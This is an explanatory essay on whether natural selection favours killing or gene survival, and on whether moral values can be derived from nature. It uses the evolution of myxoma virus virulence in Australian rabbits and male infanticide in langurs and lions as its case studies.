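# Killing, Gene Survival and Cooperation in Evolution, and Whether Values Can Be Read from Nature

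## What natural selection favours, and the gap between facts and values

Natural selection is the change in a population that occurs when heritable differences between its members affect how many descendants they leave. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed the idea in 1858, and Darwin developed it at length a year later in *On the Origin of Species*. It explains how a light-sensitive patch could become an eye over many generations without a designer. People have disagreed ever since about how to describe the process. Some say evolution is about killing, because predators, plagues and rivals remove the weak and leave the best killers. Others say it is about gene survival, and that killing matters only when it leaves more copies of the killer's genes.

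The choice between the two sounds technical, but many people expect a moral to follow from it. Darwin gave them some encouragement near the end of the *Origin*, where he traced the higher animals to "the war of nature", to "famine and death", and called their production "the most exalted object which we are capable of conceiving". A reader may conclude that famine and war are justified by what they produce. Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" encourages the same conclusion, since "fit" is a word of praise. People have also long judged made things by their purpose. A knife exists to cut, so a blunt knife is a bad knife. By the same reasoning, if selection made human beings, perhaps it made them for a purpose, and anyone who knew that purpose would know how to live. The biologist Richard Dawkins anticipated this inference. In the first chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the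 book that made the gene-survival description famous, he wrote, "I am not advocating a morality based on evolution."

### What selection requires

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
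2. Differences in fitness: individuals of different types survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, contrasts Darwin's account with Lewontin's. Darwin generalised about actual species, with their famines and wars. Lewontin's summary is best read as a conditional statement that the population will change as long as his principles hold, and those principles do not mention killing. Lewontin was explicit that they leave open why one type outdoes another. Resources need not be scarce, and he gave the example of two bacterial strains that grow in more broth than they can use and divide at different speeds. Darwin himself had counted a plant at the edge of a desert as struggling for life against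 the drought, although it faces no enemy there.

Selection can reduce a strain to a small minority without killing any of its cells. Suppose a flask holds 990 cells of a slow strain, which divides every 30 minutes, and 10 cells of a fast strain, which divides every 20, and that no cells die. In one hour the slow strain grows fourfold and the fast strain eightfold, so the ratio of fast to slow doubles every hour. The fast strain rises from 1 percent of the flask to about 24 percent after five hours, 56 percent after seven and 91 percent after ten. By then the slow strain has grown about a million-fold, but it makes up only 9 percent of the cells.

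(Every cell in this flask, fast or slow, leaves exactly two daughters, and only the timing differs. Godfrey-Smith has used cases of this kind against summaries that count offspring per parent, as Lewontin's own later version of 1978 does. The 1970 wording speaks of rates and seems to cope better.)

The principles apply even to things that are not alive. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues put a single molecule of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, into a mixture of its building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0. At those speeds, one ordinary molecule would become about a thousand in 41 minutes, and one mutant would become about 1.5 million. Without the chemical, both types doubled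 every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

A variant that kills its rivals will spread if the killing raises its share of later generations by more than the effort and danger lower it. But killing is one of many ways a variant can spread, and a killer that leaves fewer descendants than a peaceful neighbour will become rarer however well it kills.

### What fitness measures

Fitness here is the number of descendants or gene copies a variant is expected to leave, relative to its rivals. It does not mean strength or worth. A mule is strong, but its fitness is close to zero because mules are almost always sterile.

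Fitness depends on how many offspring an organism is expected to leave, which can differ from how many it actually leaves. If the fittest were simply the organisms that left the most offspring, "survival of the fittest" would be true by definition, as opponents of Darwin have long complained. Philosophers usually answer that fitness is a tendency, like fragility, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* sets out this view. A very fit animal may by bad luck never breed, just as a fragile glass may never break.

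The tendency is hard to express in numbers. The encyclopedia gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon. One organism leaves 2 offspring every year, and another leaves 1 in odd years and 3 in even years, so their averages are equal. If their descendants follow the same pattern, after ten generations the steady type has 1,024 descendants (2 to the power of 10) and the fluctuating type has only 243 (3 to the power of 5). (The encyclopedia prints 512 for the steady type, the figure for nine generations.) The gap arises because growth multiplies. Compared with the steady type, leaving 1 offspring halves a year's growth, while leaving 3 raises it by only half. Brandon concluded that no single formula covers every case, and that biologists have to look at each situation to know which features of the numbers matter. Others are still looking for a general formula.

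### Genes, bodies and Hamilton's rule

The gene-centred view holds that an evolved trait is best explained by its effect on the number of copies of the genes that produce it. George C. Williams argued for this view in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), and Dawkins brought it to a general audience ten years later. Bodies die, and in sexual species each body's combination of genes breaks up too, because each child receives a new selection of half of each parent's genes. But a short stretch of DNA can pass through thousands of generations almost unchanged, long enough for small advantages to add up. Dawkins called anything that gets copied a "replicator" and the body that carries it a "vehicle".

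The distinction between genes and bodies matters because a gene can persist even when it harms the animals that carry it. Lewontin reports that certain genes in the house mouse get into more than the expected half of the working sperm of males that carry one copy. A mouse with two copies dies or is sterile, but the genes persist because their gain at the sperm stage offsets the damage to the animal. We can predict this by counting gene copies, but not by asking what is good for mice.

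In *Cinquant'anni di egoismo*, written for the book's fiftieth anniversary, Hooper (2026) judges that its central thesis still holds after half a century of advances in genetics. Philosophers dispute more of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists several objections, including that selection needs only resemblance between generations, not exact copying. Lewontin thought selection acts mainly on individual organisms, though he allowed that his principles also apply to molecules, cells and whole populations. Most biologists use the counting of gene copies as a method, and one can accept it without believing that genes are the only things selection acts on.

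The method earned its reputation on the problem of helping. Behaviour that looks altruistic kept Darwin awake at night, as Hooper recalls, because an animal that gives up offspring for another's sake should leave fewer descendants and take its helpfulness with it. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed when that does not happen. A gene for helping spreads when

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper in offspring forgone, b is the benefit to the recipient in extra offspring, and r is relatedness. For two full siblings r is 0.5: if one of them carries a rare gene, the other has an even chance of having inherited it from the same parent.

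If an animal gives up one offspring so that its sister can raise three more, r × b is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. Counting copies gives the same answer. The lost offspring would have had a one-half chance of carrying the helper's gene, so the expected loss is 0.5 copies. The sister has a one-half chance of carrying the gene and, if she does, a one-half chance of passing it to each of her three extra young, so the expected gain is 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 copies. If the help gives her only 1.5 extra young on average, the expected gain falls to 0.375 copies, less than the 0.5 lost, and the gene declines.

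Relatedness (r) here means how much more DNA two individuals share than the population average. Two strangers have most of their DNA in common, but they share about as much with the rest of the population, including rivals, so r between strangers is about zero.

The rule can favour harming relatives as well as helping them, though readers often find it heartening because it shows how kindness can come out of a process Dawkins described as "selfish". Suppose an animal takes food from its sister, and as a result it gains one offspring and she loses 1.5. A gene for robbing sisters then has an expected gain of 0.5 copies and an expected loss of 0.375, so it spreads. Whether selection favours the helper or the robber depends on b and c.

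### Where the word "optimise" misleads

Biologists often describe natural selection as optimising, which is true in a limited sense. Variants with higher fitness tend to become more common, and selection then acts on the changed population. Repeated over many generations, this produces eyes and wings that look engineered. Darwin compared natural selection to the work of a breeder, but a breeder has a result in mind, whereas nature "selects blindly", as Jamie Weir wrote in The Freethinker in June 2026.

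Selection can therefore drive a population to extinction. The mouse gene described above spreads because selection among sperm favours it in each generation, whatever happens to the population later. Lewontin notes that in a small population, every animal can end up with two copies of the form of the gene that causes sterility, and the population then dies out.

Chance also affects which genes survive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all natural populations undergo drift, the random change in gene frequencies that comes from luck in breeding. Suppose ten animals carry twenty copies of a gene, and one copy is a new variant with a 10 percent advantage. Its expected share of the next generation is 1.1 out of 20.1, or about 5.5 percent. If the next generation's twenty copies are drawn at random, the probability that none is the new variant is 0.945 to the power of 20, or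 about 32 percent, compared with 36 percent for a variant with no advantage. Many advantageous variants have no doubt been lost this way.

Sometimes the fittest type cannot take over. Suppose animals with one copy each of two gene variants have a fitness of 1, and animals with two copies of the same variant have a fitness of 0.8. Selection brings both variants to a frequency of 50 percent and holds them there. But when the fittest animals mate with each other, half their young on average inherit two copies of the same variant, so the less fit types reappear in every generation.

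Which traits are fit also depends on what other individuals are doing. Lewontin wrote that selection of this kind is common and "may even be the rule". In Lake Tanganyika, one species of fish lives by tearing scales off other fish. Some individuals have mouths that twist to the left and others to the right, so each kind attacks from one side. Prey learn to guard the side from which most attacks come, which gives the rarer kind the advantage until it becomes more common. Neither kind of mouth is better in itself, and the two stay near equal numbers. In forests, a tree that grows taller than its neighbours gets more light, so tallness spreads. Once all the trees are tall, each has put a lot of growth into its trunk and gets about as much light as before. Saying that selection "optimises" therefore does not mean that the result is good for the species, or even for its average member.

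### What the process favours and what its products want

The philosopher Mary Midgley objected to the title of Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, saying that genes cannot be selfish "any more than atoms can be jealous". Midgley (1979) read Dawkins as arguing that human emotional nature is wholly self-interested. Dawkins replied that she had mistaken a definition for a claim about feelings. He calls an entity selfish if its behaviour promotes its own survival at others' expense, whatever it feels, if anything.

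Dawkins was right about the definition, which he had stated in the book, but Midgley was right that the word could mislead readers. In the same opening chapter, Dawkins writes that gene selfishness "will usually give rise to selfishness in individual behavior", and it takes unusual discipline to read "selfishness" there as referring only to numbers of offspring.

The reason natural selection favoured a desire can differ from what the desire is for, as the taste for sweetness shows. For ancestors who lived on wild food, ripe fruit was a good source of energy. A liking for sweetness led them to it, so those who had the liking tended to leave more descendants and passed it on to them. People today crave sweetness, not energy or gene copies, so an artificially sweetened drink with no energy in it will satisfy the craving, at least for a while.

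Contraception is the stronger case, because it touches reproduction itself. Selection favoured sexual desire because desire led to children. A couple who use contraception act on the desire and prevent the children, and they feel no contradiction, since having as many descendants as possible was never what they wanted. *The Selfish Gene* describes this as rebellion: human brains are independent enough to defy the genes, and do so "in a small way every time we use contraception". The metaphor is lively and slightly off. Rebels know whom they are disobeying. (Some writers on AI treat this split as a warning about what trained systems may come to want, and others reject the analogy.)

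The distinction also applies to kindness. Hamilton's rule explains how a disposition to help a sister could spread. It does not imply that a man who sits up with his sick sister is secretly multiplying their relatedness by the benefit to her. He may care only about her, and the evolutionary history of that care is not a hidden motive.

### From "is" to "ought"

The claims so far have been factual ones about what spreads and what dies out. David Hume observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that in every system of morality he had met, the author reasons for a time about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly puts an "ought" in every sentence. "This change is imperceptible; but is, however, of the last consequence," he wrote. Hume argued that because "ought" expresses a new relation, the author must explain how it can be "a deduction from others, which are entirely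 different from it".

Hume was asking for an explanation. He did not say outright that nobody could give one, and scholars still argue over whether he thought so. Later philosophers turned the passage into a strict rule that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. People often use G. E. Moore's term "naturalistic fallacy" for the same gap, but his original point was about defining the word "good".

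John Searle challenged Hume's law by arguing that if Jones promised to pay Smith five dollars, it follows that Jones ought to pay, because to promise is to take on an obligation. Critics reply that the practice of promising already includes a value. This dispute need not be settled here, because our relation to our genes involves no promise. Alasdair MacIntyre's example of a watch is more relevant. If a watch keeps terrible time, it follows that it is a bad watch. This reasoning can't be extended to people by claiming that humans are for copying genes, so that a childless human is a bad human. A watch gets its purpose from people who want to know the time, whereas natural selection has no aims. Selection does produce organs with functions, such as hearts that pump and tapeworm hooks that grip, but the hook's function gives nobody a reason to help the tapeworm.

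"Ought" can also mean only that an action would serve a particular goal. A poisoner whose victim recovers can correctly say, "I ought to have used more poison." In the same sense, people who want to leave as many copies of their genes as possible ought to avoid contraception, but that is no reason for people with other goals to avoid it.

Parents who feed their own children before other people's leave, on average, more copies of their genes. It does not follow that parents ought to feed their own children first, though evolutionary moralists like this kind of argument. The argument becomes valid if we add the premise that people ought to do whatever leaves the most copies of their genes. But that premise also implies that men ought to donate sperm at every clinic that will accept them and, for some values of b and c, that a sister ought to rob her sister. Hardly anyone who liked the conclusion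 about feeding children will accept those.

They could reach the same conclusion from another premise that many people already believe, that parents have a special duty to the children who depend on them. The argument then works without the sentence about gene copies. Biology may still be useful to someone who accepts this duty, for instance in finding out what leads parents to neglect a child, but the duty itself doesn't come from biology.

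Three questions therefore apply to any moral that someone draws from nature:

1. Is the biology right?
2. What value premise did the writer add?
3. Would that premise stand without the biology?

Dawkins, despite his disclaimer, provides a good first example. In the same chapter he wrote, "Let us try to teach generosity and altruism, because we are born selfish." The biology is shaky, because a selfish gene in his sense can build a generous animal, as Hamilton's rule shows, and thirty years later Dawkins himself called the words "born selfish" misleading. The added premise is that generosity is good, and it doesn't depend on the biology. If every child were generous from birth, parents would have less teaching to do but just as much reason to want generous children.

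## A rabbit virus as a test of whether selection rewards the best killer

If evolution perfects killing, a milder strain should not easily displace a virus that kills almost every animal it infects. In 1950 Australian scientists unintentionally set up something close to a test of this when they used myxoma virus to reduce the number of European rabbits. The rabbits, which settlers had brought to the country, probably numbered in the hundreds of millions by then and were ruining pasture. Myxoma virus is a South American relative of the smallpox virus. Its natural host is a forest rabbit, the tapeti, in which it causes a skin lump that disappears after some weeks. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, a disease in which the head and eyelids swell and the immune system fails. The strain used in Australia killed an estimated 99.8 percent of the rabbits it infected.

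Selection had probably never favoured that death rate. Kerr, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, think it likely that the key viral proteins evolved in the virus's American hosts, where they suppress the immune response just enough for the virus to persist in the skin. In a European rabbit, the same proteins cripple the whole immune system. The question was whether the virus would stay so lethal in Australia.

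### Fenner's grades

Between March and November 1950, researchers inoculated wild rabbits with myxoma virus at five sites in the Murray Valley, in south-eastern Australia. The disease spread poorly and seemed to die out, but it came back in December. Floods had let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country, and a mosquito that probes the swollen skin of an infected rabbit carries the virus to the next rabbit on its mouthparts. Marshall, Dyce and colleagues report in *Studies in the Epidemiology of Infectious Myxomatosis of Rabbits* that within three months people had recognised cases across more than 600,000 square miles.

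Frank Fenner, professor of microbiology at the Australian National University, decided to follow what happened to the virus. Counting deaths in the field was nearly hopeless because, as Fenner, Marshall and Woodroofe explained in another paper of the same series, it was so hard to find out how many rabbits had lived in an area before the disease arrived. Fenner's group therefore collected virus from the field and gave a low dose of each sample to a few laboratory rabbits, usually five or six. These rabbits were the same species as the wild ones, but their ancestors had not lived through the epidemics, so if later samples killed fewer of them, the virus had changed.

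Six rabbits are too few to separate a strain that kills 99.8 percent from one that kills 96 percent, since either will usually kill all six. So Fenner also recorded how long the animals lived, and sorted the strains into five grades:

| Grade | Laboratory rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | 13 days or less |
| 2 | 95–99% | 14–16 days |
| 3 | 70–95% | 17–28 days |
| 4 | 50–70% | 29–50 days |
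| 5 | under 50% | not defined |

The only two samples tested from the first summer were both grade 1. Of six from the autumn of 1952, two were grade 1 and the others were grade 2 or 3. These early samples are very small, but the later ones are larger, and for the next 30 years most Australian samples were grade 3. Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012) point out in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* that slightly weakened strains came to dominate within two years, even though people were still releasing virulent virus.

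A similar but unplanned experiment followed in Europe. In June 1952 a French landowner inoculated two rabbits on his estate with a separate, equally lethal Brazilian strain, and by the next year the disease had reached Britain. When researchers graded 222 British samples in 1962, 64 percent were grade 3.

A grade 3 myxoma virus is milder only by comparison with deadlier strains. It still kills at least seven in ten unprotected rabbits, so myxoma gives little support to the idea that nature favors gentleness.

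### Why the deadliest strain lost

A mosquito picks up enough virus to pass on only if the rabbit's skin contains a lot of it. Grade 1 strains reached that level fast but killed the rabbit soon afterwards. The grade 5 strain in Fenner's mosquito experiments spread badly, probably because the rabbit's immune system controlled it too quickly. Grade 4 strains kept the skin infectious for weeks and spread best.

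The theorists Roy Anderson and Robert May later turned this into a general account of virulence, the harm a parasite does to its host. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of the field, sets out the formula behind it. The number of new infections that one case causes is

R0 = βS / (μ + α + γ)

where β is the transmission rate, S is the density of hosts that can still catch the disease, μ is the rate at which hosts die of other causes, α is the extra death rate due to the parasite, and γ is the rate at which hosts recover. The top line, βS, is the number of new infections one case causes per day. The bottom line adds up the three ways in which a case can end. If cases end at a total rate of 0.04 a day, the average case lasts 1/0.04 = 25 days. Multiplying infections per day by days gives infections per case.

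If α could fall with nothing else changing, R0 would rise, and selection would push the parasite towards harmlessness. The trade-off theory assumes that a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host is easier to catch but also does more damage, so β and α rise together. As an illustration not based on rabbit data, suppose that βS equals the square root of α and that μ + γ is 0.02 a day.

| α (per day) | Hosts the parasite kills | New infections per day | Days infectious | R0 |
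|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20% | 0.071 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.141 | 25 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 83% | 0.316 | 8.3 | 2.6 |

The deadliest strain causes more than twice as many infections per day as the middle one, but each host is infectious for only a third as long. With this square-root rule, R0 is always highest where α equals μ + γ.

R0 doesn't measure how fast a strain spreads, which matters early in an epidemic. While nearly every host is still uninfected, the deadliest strain in the table grows fastest. Each case causes 0.316 new cases a day, and cases end at a rate of only 0.12 a day. This changes as uninfected hosts run short. If infection with any strain protects against the others, and only 30 percent of the original hosts can still catch the disease, daily infections per case fall to 30 percent of the figures in the table. Each case of the middle strain then causes 0.042 new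 cases a day, while cases end at a rate of 0.040, so the strain still grows slightly. The deadliest strain causes 0.095 new cases a day per case, but its cases end at a rate of 0.12, so it declines, as does the mildest. The strain with the highest R0 eventually outcompetes the others because it can keep spreading with the fewest susceptible hosts.

All this depends on the square root, which means that each extra unit of virulence adds less transmission than the last. If βS rose in direct proportion to α, R0 would keep rising however deadly the parasite became, and *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* predicts maximum virulence in that case. Only measurement can show how transmission changes with virulence in a real parasite. The evidence for myxoma is good because experiments with fleas, the main carriers in Britain, gave similar results to those with mosquitoes.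 Rabbits that died early or recovered infected few fleas. Those that stayed ill for several weeks and then died infected the most.

### Resistance and the return of lethal strains

The rabbits were evolving too. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers took non-immune young rabbits from each generation and infected them with the same grade 3 strain. Over seven years and seven epidemics, the death rate fell from 90 percent to 26 percent. Resistant rabbits still caught the virus but controlled it better.

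That changed how virulent a strain had to be to spread well. A strain that lasted for weeks in a laboratory rabbit might now disappear too soon from a wild one, while a strain that killed laboratory rabbits rather quickly might last about the right length of time to spread. The 2015 review by Kerr and colleagues gives this as the most likely reason why grade 3 dominated in the field, although grade 4 had spread best in the laboratory.

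By the 1990s the virus had changed again. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most samples from that decade caused a highly lethal collapse of the immune system in laboratory rabbits, similar to septic shock, which the 1950s strains had not done. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* describes the same syndrome from later British viruses, which had evolved to cause it through different mutations. Selection is a better explanation than luck for this similarity, because the two virus populations developed the same unusual effect separately.

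Those death rates come from laboratory rabbits, which had evolved no defence, so they don't by themselves show that selection had gone back to rewarding killing. In wild rabbits of the time, the 1990s viruses killed about half or fewer. Most wild rabbits could by then survive even the original strain of 1950. The virus had become more dangerous to laboratory rabbits largely because it had adapted to the growing resistance of wild ones.

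Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues (2022), in *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia*, tested viruses collected between 2012 and 2015 and found almost the whole range of virulence grades. In one trial, the deadliest strain killed all six susceptible rabbits in about nine days on average. The mildest took 23 days and was counted as fatal in five of six. It killed none in a line of laboratory rabbits that turned out to have some natural resistance. The researchers doubt that the modern grades mean the same as Fenner's, because many rabbits died of overwhelming bacterial infections that their immune systems had stopped fighting. In earlier work, antibacterial drugs had prolonged the survival of rabbits infected with a modern virus, but not of those infected with the 1950 strain.

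They hypothesise that selection favoured viruses that suppress inflammation in the skin, since uninflamed skin does not scab over and stays infectious for longer. In some strains the suppression is strong enough to kill an unprotected rabbit. If they are right, the new lethality is a by-product of better transmission, as the original lethality was of life in the tapeti.

(Laboratory grades are also a poor guide to how many wild rabbits die. Cooke (2022), in *Fifty-year review*, describes a site in Western Australia where myxomatosis killed an estimated 80 to 96 percent of young rabbits when fleas carried it, but at most 57 percent when mosquitoes did. Cooke's explanation is that fleas infect rabbits in the cold months, when they are very young.)

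A virus can also make more copies of itself by infecting new host species. In Europe, a myxoma virus that acquired DNA from another poxvirus now spreads among hares as well as rabbits. The virus probably had little trouble entering hare cells. Poxviruses attach to molecules common to many animals, and the main barrier to infection is the immune defence inside the cell, according to ASU News' *How a rabbit virus learned to infect hares* (2025).

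### When killing the host pays

Some parasites must kill their hosts to reproduce, so a strain that let its host live would leave no descendants. *Pasteuria ramosa*, a bacterium that lives in water fleas, fills its host with spores that get out only when the host dies. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* uses this bacterium as a test case for the trade-off theory. The young of many parasitic wasps also kill the caterpillars they feed on, which has troubled moralists since Darwin.

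Even so, the fastest killer does not necessarily win. Suppose a parasite makes a million spores a day from day 10 onward, while predators eat 5 percent of the hosts each day, destroying the spores inside them. A parasite that kills on day 10 releases no spores. Killing on day 20 yields 3.6 million spores on average, day 30 yields 4.3 million, and day 50 only 3.1 million, because by then predators have eaten most of the hosts. *Empirical Support for Optimal Virulence in a Castrating Parasite* reports a similar pattern in a real host-killing parasite. Parasites that killed too early had not finished developing their spores, and those that killed late also did worse. Seasons may matter too. In *Host phenology can drive the evolution of intermediate virulence strategies*, MacDonald, Akçay and Brisson (2022) present a model in which the timing of the hosts' active season can favour an intermediate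 killing time even without the usual trade-off.

A parasite that can spread from a living host may also do better by killing faster if its host is likely to die soon anyway. In the worked example, the best α equals μ + γ, so if other causes of death raise μ + γ from 0.02 to 0.08, the best α also rises to 0.08. *Effects of shortened host life span* describes this as a general prediction with exceptions. By contrast, a parasite that passes from parent to offspring needs its host to breed. *Vertical Transmission Selects for Reduced Virulence in a Plant Virus* reports that a virus spreading this way evolved to do less harm.

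The trade-off is not universal. *The three Ts* lists evidence from mouse malaria, HIV and several other infections for a link between virulence and transmission. But *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* compiled 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment, some of which must kill their host to spread, and found no common relationship between virulence and transmission. *Infection burdens and virulence under heat stress* found that when hosts overheat, the number of parasites they carry rarely tracks the harm they suffer, although the theory usually assumes that it does. The link may also be weaker in some of the recent Australian viruses, since they seem to spread through the skin of the head, where mosquitoes feed, without necessarily being deadlier.

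These findings count against any rule that parasites settle at a middling level of harm, but they do not support the idea that selection rewards killing. By definition, natural selection preserves lethality only to the extent that lethality, or a trait that comes with it, helps a parasite's genes get copied. The rabbit virus is evidence that the difference between killing and reproducing matters in practice. Within about two years, a strain that killed 99.8 percent of its hosts lost to strains that killed slightly fewer and took longer to do so. The virus gained nothing from a rabbit's death itself, whereas an animal that kills a rival's young may gain from the death.

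## Infanticide in langurs and lions

Until the 1970s, most students of animal behaviour thought that animals rarely killed their own kind. The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz popularised this view in a 1963 book. In his account, a losing wolf turns its unprotected throat towards the winner, which stops the winner from biting. According to a review of the English edition, *On Aggression*, his general rule was that the most dangerous animals have the most reliable inhibitions against killing. On this view, humans had only weak inhibitions when they invented weapons, because they can hardly kill each other with their bare hands. Lorenz believed such restraint had evolved because it helped preserve the species.

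Biologists who assumed that selection works for the good of the species had trouble explaining why animals kill infants. Hrdy and Hausfater recall in *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide* that these biologists could offer only two explanations: either the killer was abnormal, or the killing protected the group from overcrowding. But in a population where most males spare infants, a heritable tendency to kill them will spread if males who kill father more young as a result, even if the population raises fewer young. Group selection, in which some groups survive or reproduce better than others, could in principle oppose this. Hrdy and Hausfater think it would need populations that exchange few migrants and often die out, and such conditions are rare among vertebrates.

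### What a male gains by killing infants

In 1971 Sarah Blaffer Hrdy, then a Harvard graduate student, went to India to study Hanuman langurs, monkeys whose males sometimes killed infants. She thought crowding was the cause. One of her teachers had mentioned the killings as a supposed effect of high density, and John Calhoun had reported in 1962 that rats in crowded pens neglected, killed and ate their young. In an interview with Sridhar (2018), *Revisiting Hrdy 1974*, she called her plan naive. After a short first stay at Mount Abu, in Rajasthan, she knew her hypothesis was wrong. Males that had probably fathered a troop's infants tolerated them. The attackers were males that had come in from outside the troop, and they attacked only unweaned infants.

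A troop there typically had one adult male and several females, and bachelor males regularly tried to drive him out. Daly and Perry (2022) report in *Sexual Selection and the Treatment of Predecessors' Progeny by Replacement Mates* that when the bachelors succeeded, nursing infants soon disappeared, and that on a few occasions Hrdy or a local informant saw the new male make a fatal attack. According to Time's *Animals That Kill Their Young*, she spent 1,500 hours watching langurs between 1971 and 1975 and documented 39 disappearances. Most of the evidence was therefore circumstantial. Hrdy told Sridhar that her 1974 paper had not distinguished carefully enough between infants that vanished and infants that were seen being attacked. Before mailing copies to colleagues, she changed a column heading by hand to "Infants killed or missing".

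Her explanation was that nursing suppresses ovulation. A female feeding another male's infant can't conceive by the newcomer, but she becomes fertile sooner if the infant dies. This matters to a male who may soon lose the troop to another male.

The time male lions gain by killing cubs can matter a great deal. A coalition of males holds a pride for about 24 months on average, and cubs are at risk from incoming males until they are at least nine months old. A lioness who loses small cubs in a takeover conceives again about 4.4 months later. Pregnancy lasts about three and a half months, so the new males' cubs are born around month 8 after the takeover and reach nine months around month 17. If the males had spared the earlier cubs, their own would have been born about eight months later on average and reached nine months around month 25, after the average coalition has lost the pride.

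### The crowding objection

Many scientists rejected Hrdy's explanation. One senior anthropologist objected after a talk and then stormed out, and others wrote to *American Scientist* asking whether normal monkeys could behave like this. Critics blamed the killings on crowding or human interference. They had a fair point about the evidence, since observers at some sites in India and Nepal had seen no infanticide.

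The two explanations predict different victims. If crowding makes males violent, they should attack any weak infant nearby, including their own. If Hrdy was right, they should attack unweaned infants they did not father, and then father the mothers' next young.

Field workers soon found infanticide in places that were not crowded. Borries's *Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs* reports 25 attacks on 11 infants, one of them fatal, at Ramnagar in southern Nepal between 1990 and 1996. Two years after that paper, Borries and colleagues published DNA tests from Nepal. In all 16 cases for which they had samples, the male that had attacked or killed the infant was not its father. In four cases where the mother gave birth again after a killing, the presumed killer was the likely father of the new infant. The 16 cases are strong evidence against indiscriminate violence,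 but four births are too few to show how often a killer fathers the mother's next infant.

Other results fit less well. In one study at Jodhpur, in Rajasthan, mothers who lost infants gave birth again only 2.1 months sooner on average. In another, 5 of 12 killings did not match the prediction, because the victims were more than eight months old.

A male cannot check an infant's genes directly. Hrdy suspected that he instead attacks or spares it according to whether he has mated with its mother before. This would explain why an infant taken from another troop was safe as long as a female he knew was carrying it.

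Crowding may still affect how often males kill infants. Moore (1999), in *Population density, social pathology, and behavioral ecology*, collected counts from 238 langur troops, of which 172 had a single adult male. New males usually take over such troops abruptly, which is when killing infants is most likely to benefit them. Moore argues that the number of males per troop depends on population density, so density could change the opportunities for infanticide without making any male abnormal. He also doubts that males need a specific inherited programme for killing infants, since general hostility to strangers might produce the same pattern.

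*Female Resistance to Invading Males Increases Infanticide in Langurs* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2011) reports that in a snub-nosed species, invading males tried to monopolise all the females, including nursing mothers, and the infants' deaths looked more accidental than deliberate. Experienced mothers who quickly accepted the new male usually kept their infants. A tendency to treat nursing mothers roughly can still spread if it brings males more offspring, whether or not they intend to kill.

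Daly and Perry think that some critics held on to the pathology explanation because they assumed that only good things could be natural. That is an appeal to nature in reverse: infanticide is bad, so it can't be natural. The biology was wrong, and the value premise does badly too. Biologists who now accept that infanticide is natural in langurs have not concluded that it is good. (The philosopher Philippa Foot's attempt to ground goodness in what is natural for a species has to deal with the same cases.)

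Daly and Perry regard the killing of stepchildren by humans as a rare by-product of the fact that stepparents on average care less for the children than birth parents do, not as an adaptation. Between 1974 and 1990, Canadian stepfathers beat preschool children to death at more than 120 times the rate of birth fathers living with their children. Even so, this was less than one death a year per 3,000 children living with stepfathers. There is no evidence that such killing ever raised the killers' fitness, and in societies without police the victim's relatives might take revenge.

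### Which mammals do it, and how females respond

If males benefit from infanticide because it lets them breed sooner, it should be common in species where losing an infant makes a mother fertile sooner and rare in others. Lukas and Huchard tested this on 260 species in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies* (2014). They classed 119 as infanticidal, each with a clear record of an adult male killing an infant in the wild. The other 141 had no such record, even though observers had watched mothers and young for more than three breeding seasons. Because related species may have inherited a habit from a common ancestor, they corrected for ancestry.

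| Kind of species | Number of species | Share with infanticide by males |
|---|---|---|
| Females breed once a year | 134 | 28% |
| Females do not breed yearly | 97 | 76% |
| Stable groups of both sexes | 112 | 66% |
| Solitary | 78 | 40% |
| Groups of females only | 31 | 23% |
| Pairs | 39 | 18% |

The first two rows are the most informative. Where females breed every year in a fixed season, a mother who loses her infant usually has to wait for the next season anyway, so the killer gains nothing. Infanticide is also associated with strong but brief control of breeding by a few males. The top male fathered a median of 67 percent of the young in species with infanticide and 35 percent in species without it, and he kept his position for about two birth intervals rather than four. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because they include only five or six species without infanticide.

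An earlier study had proposed that the danger of infanticide drove some primates to live in pairs, with the father guarding the young. The 2014 comparison found no evidence of this in mammals generally, as Science News reported in *Study finds lack of evidence for infanticide link to monogamy*.

Females seem to have evolved other defences. If a female mates with several males, any of them who kills her infant risks killing his own offspring. Their sperm also compete inside her, which favours males with large testes. Lukas and Huchard found that testes grew larger, relative to body size, in lineages where infanticide had existed for longer, and that infanticide tended to disappear where testes had become very large. Testis size is only an indirect measure of how many males a female mates with, but this order of events is consistent with multiple mating being a successful defence.

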